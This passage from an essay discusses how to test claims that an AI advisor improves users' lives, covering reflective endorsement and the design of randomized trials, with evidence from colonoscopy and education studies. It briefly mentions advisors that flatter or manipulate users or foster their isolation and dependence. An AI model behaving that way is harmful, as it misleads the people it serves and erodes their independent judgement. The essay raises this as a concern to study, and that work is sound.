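A critic also should not assume that people in the user's position could not have thought otherwise. Sen argues that even in a society that keeps women out of skilled jobs, people don't have to believe that women lack the skill, because some who live there recognize that this is false. Long-term users who share the advisor's vocabulary but still doubt its effects are useful witnesses for the same reason. It is harder to dismiss them as ignorant, as one might an outsider, or as captured by the advisor, as one might an enthusiast.

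Finally, the critic should be able to say what would change her mind. If she thinks clients praise their counsellor only because they can't cope without him, then a client who stopped seeing him years ago, copes well and still praises him should count as evidence against her view.

### Would she endorse it on reflection?

One proposal is to ask whether the user would approve of her reliance on the advisor if she thought about it properly, which respects her authority without taking every compliment at face value. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI system to behave, accepts users' reliance on Claude if they "would endorse [it] on reflection". A user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, so relying on Claude for it is fine. It is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. If she relies on Claude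 for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

The test handles some cases better than praise or behaviour does. It separates what people do from what they approve of, as with the many smokers who smoke every day and wish they didn't. It also doesn't treat all dependence on others as bad. Most people who rely on an accountant would, after thinking about it, happily continue.

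The test's weak point is the word "would". If it means what the user says when asked to reflect, a thoroughly converted user will pass easily, because she will use the standards the advisor gave her. If it means what she would say with perfect information and no bias, nobody can observe the answer. Whoever applies the test then has to guess, and may attribute his own opinions to her. An advisor that applies it to its own users also has a stake in the result.

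People may also fail to endorse help that benefits them. A proud man may be ashamed of needing a counsellor who does him much good. A widow who has learned to think that care is for other people might, on reflection, decline a doctor's help. So endorsement is neither necessary nor sufficient for benefit. It works better as a test of whether relying on an advisor respects the person's own judgement, which is closer to how Anthropic uses it.

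The constitution relies partly on users' endorsement, but it also draws on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, and it describes flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive. This standard doesn't depend on the user's approval. But the constitution also expresses the hope that people will leave conversations feeling better off, and users of a flattering chatbot often do.

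For a user's endorsement to carry much weight, she would need to know what she has given up by relying on the advisor, including things other than money, such as the help she used to ask of her brother. She would need to hear the best case against the advisor from someone who didn't learn it from the advisor, ideally a former user who left. She should compare what she wants now with what she wanted before she began, in her own words from the time if she has them, though she need not defer to her earlier self. She also needs an alternative she could live with, because a woman who has nobody else to talk to can't calmly consider whether to give up her only confidant.

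She should also think about how she came to approve. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman argues roughly that a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she acquired it. The man who learned to read at 40 can admit that his teacher gave him his love of books and still love them as much. A client may stop feeling grateful to her counsellor if she discovers that the counsellor ran down her friends because lonely clients stay longer. Someone else influenced the values of both, but only the client's approval depended on not knowing how.

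The user has to do some of this reflection away from the advisor, or it won't be an independent check. Even then, a client can't work out by reflection alone how well she would have slept without ten years of sessions. She needs other evidence about that before she can sensibly decide whether to endorse the sessions.

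## What would have to be measured to test a claim of benefit

A trial can provide some of the evidence that a user can't get by reflection, though its result applies to a group of people like her rather than to her alone. To test a company's claim that its AI advisor improves users' lives, for example, researchers must decide what to compare those lives with, what to measure, how many people to recruit and how to handle those who drop out.

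### Starting, stopping and refusing to stop

Researchers could estimate the effect of starting to use the advisor by giving it to a random half of the people who want it and making the others wait. They could use a removal experiment to estimate the effect of stopping. They could also try to estimate the advisor's effect on people who would refuse to stop using it, a group that probably includes its warmest admirers. One of these effects can be good while another is bad.

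During a colonoscopy, for example, doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date.

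| Period | Colonoscopies | Doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |
| Afterwards, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |

Doctors found adenomas most often before they ever used AI, less often with it, and least often without it after it was introduced. On these figures, both starting to use AI and stopping made them worse. Someone who looked only at the months after AI arrived would conclude that it helped, because in that period doctors did better with it than without it.

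Each of those two gaps is about three percentage points and could be chance. The six-point fall in unaided detection is less likely to be chance, since its margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, but AI may not have caused it. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the later period. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against blaming AI alone. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to tasks the software doesn't do. They think this is harmless if hospitals maintain unaided skills, for example by scheduling practice with the AI off. Replying to them and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues said that their study was meant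 to generate hypotheses.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a single centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, reports that more than 4,700 matched cases showed no decline in unaided detection, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study's research team included developers of the software. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Forty-two of the hospitals, chosen at random, had AI devices. Detection rose among doctors of every skill level. The comparison hospitals had not been equipped with the devices, so their doctors were much less likely to have lost skills by relying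 on them. The American study is therefore better evidence about the effect of starting to use AI, which probably does help. The Polish figures still show why researchers can't infer the effect of starting from the effect of stopping.

Researchers can't assign people to stop if they refuse, but they could estimate how stopping would affect them by offering other users different payments to stop. They might offer existing users $50, $200 or $800, chosen at random, to give up the advisor for a month. If higher offers bring in people who suffer more from stopping, those who refuse even $800 would probably suffer more still. This is an extrapolation, and it doesn't show whether they would have been better off never starting. A trial of starting does include people who would later refuse to stop, because it recruits them before they depend on the advisor. However, researchers can't identify them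 on the waiting list.

The company's claim is about benefit, so the trial should mainly test the effect of starting to use the chatbot. Researchers could recruit people as they try to sign up, then give half of them access at once and the rest after a year. Those who wait should be free to use other chatbots, because many of them would do that if this one didn't exist. To test the effect of stopping as well, the researchers could ask for volunteers among the users at the end of the year and randomly choose half of them to stop for two months.

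### Which measures to use

Random assignment doesn't stop people from giving biased answers later, and every available measure has some weakness.

| Measure | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Users rate their lives before they start and again later | Misremembering the starting point | Hope, politeness and changed standards |
| Records of health, earnings, debt or grades | Wishful answers | Nobody records loneliness or worry |
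| Reports from friends or relatives who don't know the person's group | The user's stake in the answer | They see only part of her life, and may guess her group |
| Assessors who don't know the person's group | The assessor's own hopes for the advisor | What the user tells them may be biased or reveal her group |
| Tests taken without the advisor | Credit for work the advisor did | They ignore help that will still be available tomorrow |

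Records can reveal changes that surveys miss. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) notes that surveys show little change in how students study, but it also examines 3.2 million learning interactions on ALEKS, a mathematics platform. The time college students spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 27% in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 31% for high-school students and did not detectably change for ten-year-olds. These times alone can't show whether students benefited, because a student who finishes sooner may have become more efficient. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto needed separate evidence from placement tests to study what students had learned.

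A friend or relative can report things that don't appear in official records. Researchers might ask a user's sister how often the user has seemed low this month, without mentioning AI. At the end of the study, they should also ask her to guess which group the user was in. If most relatives guess correctly, they weren't really blind to the assignment, although some may have guessed from a real improvement.

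Blinding assessors is easiest when they judge a piece of work. To judge a person's life as a whole, they could read interview transcripts from which someone else has removed every mention of the advisor.

### Performance without the advisor

An advisor can make a person's work look better without teaching her anything. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students, who practised mathematics with GPT-4 or with only their books and notes. One version of the AI, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another, GPT Tutor, had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

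| Compared with students without AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in practice, with AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Marks in the exam, without AI | 17% lower | About the same |

Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that students with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

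The trial took place in one Turkish school in 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Most students with GPT Base asked it for answers, which Dolan reports were right only 51% of the time. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but wrong answers weren't the whole problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the correct solution to every fraction problem in advance. In the better of their two experiments on fractions, people who had practised with it for a few minutes then solved 71% of problems alone, while those who had practised without it solved 77%.

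Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Three or four graders marked each essay without knowing who had used AI, and the AI group's unaided essays also seemed somewhat better. Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

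How people use the AI may explain much of the disagreement. Most of the undergraduates who used it asked it to explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work handed in much better essays at first, but had lost that advantage a week later. The students chose how to use it, so this is weak evidence by itself. However, Contractor and Reyes also list six experiments that steered people towards using AI as a tutor, which raised later scores in four of them. Few studies have followed people for long. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes one in which students who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.

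The undergraduates who had been allowed to use AI judged its effect surprisingly well. They thought it had raised their scores on the later test by 3.0 points on average, close to the measured 3.9. Those who had not been allowed to use it thought it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points. The Turkish students with GPT Base also seem to have thought AI made little difference to what they learned, but they were wrong. The undergraduates who used AI may have been able to detect its effect, or "not much" may be a common guess that happened to be right in their case.

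Users can see how well they do with help, but this is a misleading guide to how well they would do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with AI and then alone. Alone, they gave about 3.4 correct answers a minute, about 0.2 fewer than with AI.

A test without the advisor can also understate its benefit. Glasses help only while they are worn, and a user who will always have the AI may not need to manage alone. The trial should therefore test people with their usual help and without it. For an advisor on everyday life, researchers could give everyone an invented problem, such as a threatening letter from a landlord, and have blinded assessors mark the replies people write under each condition.

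### How many people the trial needs

The number depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. If d is that effect in standard deviations, then for two equal groups

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

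| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 174 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 |

Most of the effects on well-being in the chatbot trials were 0.1 SD or smaller, so the company should plan for about 1,570 people per group. If it recruited only 174 per group and found no difference, the margin of error would run from about 0.2 SD worse to 0.2 SD better, so it could not say that the advisor had no effect.

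Recording everyone's scores before the trial starts protects it from faulty memory and reduces the number of participants it needs. If r is the correlation between people's first and final scores, adjusting for the first score multiplies the number needed by (1 − r²). With r at 0.7, the trial needs about 800 participants instead of 1,570.

People who are offered the advisor but don't use it shrink the measured benefit. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *The GPT Surprise*, offered GPT-4 to some of the students in a free online coding course, and only 14.2% of those students used it before the exam. At that rate of use, an advisor that raised its users' well-being by 0.3 SD would raise the group's average by about 0.04 SD, and detecting that would take more than 8,000 people per group. Recruiting people who are already trying to sign up avoids most of this problem.

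### People who disappear

People missing from the data can reverse a result, as the coding course also shows. Nie and colleagues randomly chose which of 5,831 students would be offered GPT-4, but the exam was optional.

| | Offered GPT-4 | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 44.1% | 48.4% |
| Average score of those who took it | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Average if everyone absent scores zero | 38.4 | 41.7 |

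GPT-4 looks slightly helpful if we ignore the students who skipped the optional exam and harmful if we give them zero. Ignoring them may overstate the benefit, because the offer of GPT-4 may have put off weaker students and so raised the average score of those who remained. Giving them zero treats them as having learned nothing, when they may have learned something.

Lee (2005), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, proposed a way to set limits on the true effect. Suppose the offer of GPT-4 put some students off the exam and attracted nobody to it. Then some of the control students who took the exam would have stayed away if they had received the offer. Their share is

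(48.4 − 44.1) ÷ 48.4 = 8.9%

Removing them would leave two comparable groups, but nobody knows who they are. Lee's method therefore estimates the effect twice, once without the lowest-scoring 8.9% of the control group and once without the highest-scoring 8.9%. The true effect should lie between the two estimates, apart from sampling error.

Without the individual scores, we can work out the widest possible limits on the offer's effect. If the 8.9% all scored zero, the other control students averaged 94.5, and the offer lowered scores by 7.5 points. If they all scored 100, the others averaged 84.7, and the offer raised scores by 2.3 points. Lee's method would give a narrower range because it uses students' actual scores.

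*Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes* explains that the method assumes group assignment changes participation in the same direction for everyone it affects. This may not hold for the coding course. Among students from the least developed countries, 42.3% of those offered GPT-4 took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those not offered it. There were only 180 such students, so the difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, researchers should calculate the limits for those countries separately.

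Researchers can also create the problem by excluding people. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems or failed an attention check. That removed 43 of the 163 people who practised alone but only 6 of the 191 who practised with AI, which could supply the answers for people who couldn't do fractions. The AI group then did 0.45 SD worse in the unaided test. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment and excluded people based on a test taken before the AI appeared, the gap was only 0.20 SD.

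Losing track of even a few patients can undermine a trial's result. Akl, Briel and colleagues, in *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up*, checked trials in five leading medical journals that had reported significant results. Among trials that lost patients, the typical loss was 6%, yet up to a third of the results stopped being significant under plausible assumptions about what happened to the missing patients. *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* found a typical loss of 2% in newer trials, with between 2% and 16% of results vulnerable to such losses.

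The company's trial should therefore pay both groups equally for answering questions, and keep asking people who have stopped using the advisor. Researchers should also pick a random sample of the participants they lose contact with and search for them as hard as Joan McCord searched for the Cambridge-Somerville men. Akl and colleagues cite African HIV programmes in which a tracker found that death rates were five times higher among patients who had dropped out of contact than among those who hadn't.

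### How to interview users

Questionnaires miss things that nobody thought to ask about, so the trial should collect testimony too. Researchers should interview people on the waiting list and everyone who started using the advisor, or a random sample of those who started, including people who left after a day. An interviewer who doesn't know which group a person is in can begin by asking how the past year has gone and what made the most difference. If people on the waiting list describe a better year as often as users do, the users' better years are not evidence that the advisor helped.

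The interviewer should then ask for dated events that someone could check. "It made me more confident" is hard to test. If a user says the advisor helped her notice in March that she was paying for two insurance policies, and that she cancelled one, she can show a bank statement. People on the waiting list cancel policies too, so researchers should count such events in both groups.

Before a user starts consulting the advisor, researchers should ask her what she would expect to see in six months if it were doing nothing for her. She might say that she would still be quarrelling with her sister every week, which the researchers can later check with the sister. If the user says that nothing could convince her that the advisor wasn't helping, her praise should count for very little.

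The trial could include a third group with a dummy advisor, to find out how much praise a useless advisor gets. The dummy would be as friendly and fluent as the real advisor, but it would give suggestions the real advisor had written for somebody else with a similar problem. Researchers would have to screen these suggestions for safety and tell all participants in advance that they might get a dummy. The dummy might do some good, so the comparison would show only what tailored advice adds. If a dummy seems too deceptive, a rival advisor could replace it, though researchers would then be comparing two advisors that might both work.

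### Objections to such a trial

One objection is that no measure of a good life is neutral. Counting earnings favours an advisor that makes people ambitious, while counting time with friends favours one that makes them less so. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each person, before random assignment, what she wants to change in the coming year and how much each change matters to her. A year later, assessors who don't know which group she was in can judge her progress. Because her aims may have changed by then, everyone in both groups should also write a new list, and the researchers should publish results for both lists. If the advisor's users do better than the other group on both lists, the choice of list doesn't matter, but if they do better only on the new one, the researchers should tell readers that the result depends on values the advisor may have taught its users. Researchers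 should also track things that almost anyone would consider bad, such as unpayable debts and having nobody to call in an emergency.

AI also changes so quickly that a model may be out of date before a long trial of it ends. Contractor and Reyes's paper is dated October 2026, but their students used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn from ChatGPT in February. Researchers could instead test the service, with whatever updates the company makes, rather than one model. A new group of users could start every three months, each with its own waiting list, so that researchers could see whether the effect was changing. They can also run short trials during the long one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British schools that randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or to messages drafted by an AI. The trial quickly showed how well students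 corrected their mistakes with each, but it couldn't isolate the effect of using AI for months because the same students had both.

The most serious objection to a trial, that withholding help may be unethical, assumes that the advisor helps, which is what the trial is meant to find out. The Cambridge-Somerville boys who had no counsellor do not seem to have been worse off without one. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) notes that a 2025 American guideline made no recommendation on AI because evidence on long-term outcomes was lacking. The Polish researchers could switch AI on and off by date because colonoscopy with and without it were both routine care, and in the British schools every student had a tutor.

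People waiting for the AI advisor would likewise keep their friends, doctors and other chatbots. An independent committee could review the results partway through and end the wait if the advisor was clearly helping, or end the trial if it was doing harm. People in a crisis shouldn't have to wait, so the researchers would have to offer them help immediately and leave them out of the main trial. A separate trial could assign them to trained human counsellors, with or without the AI advisor.
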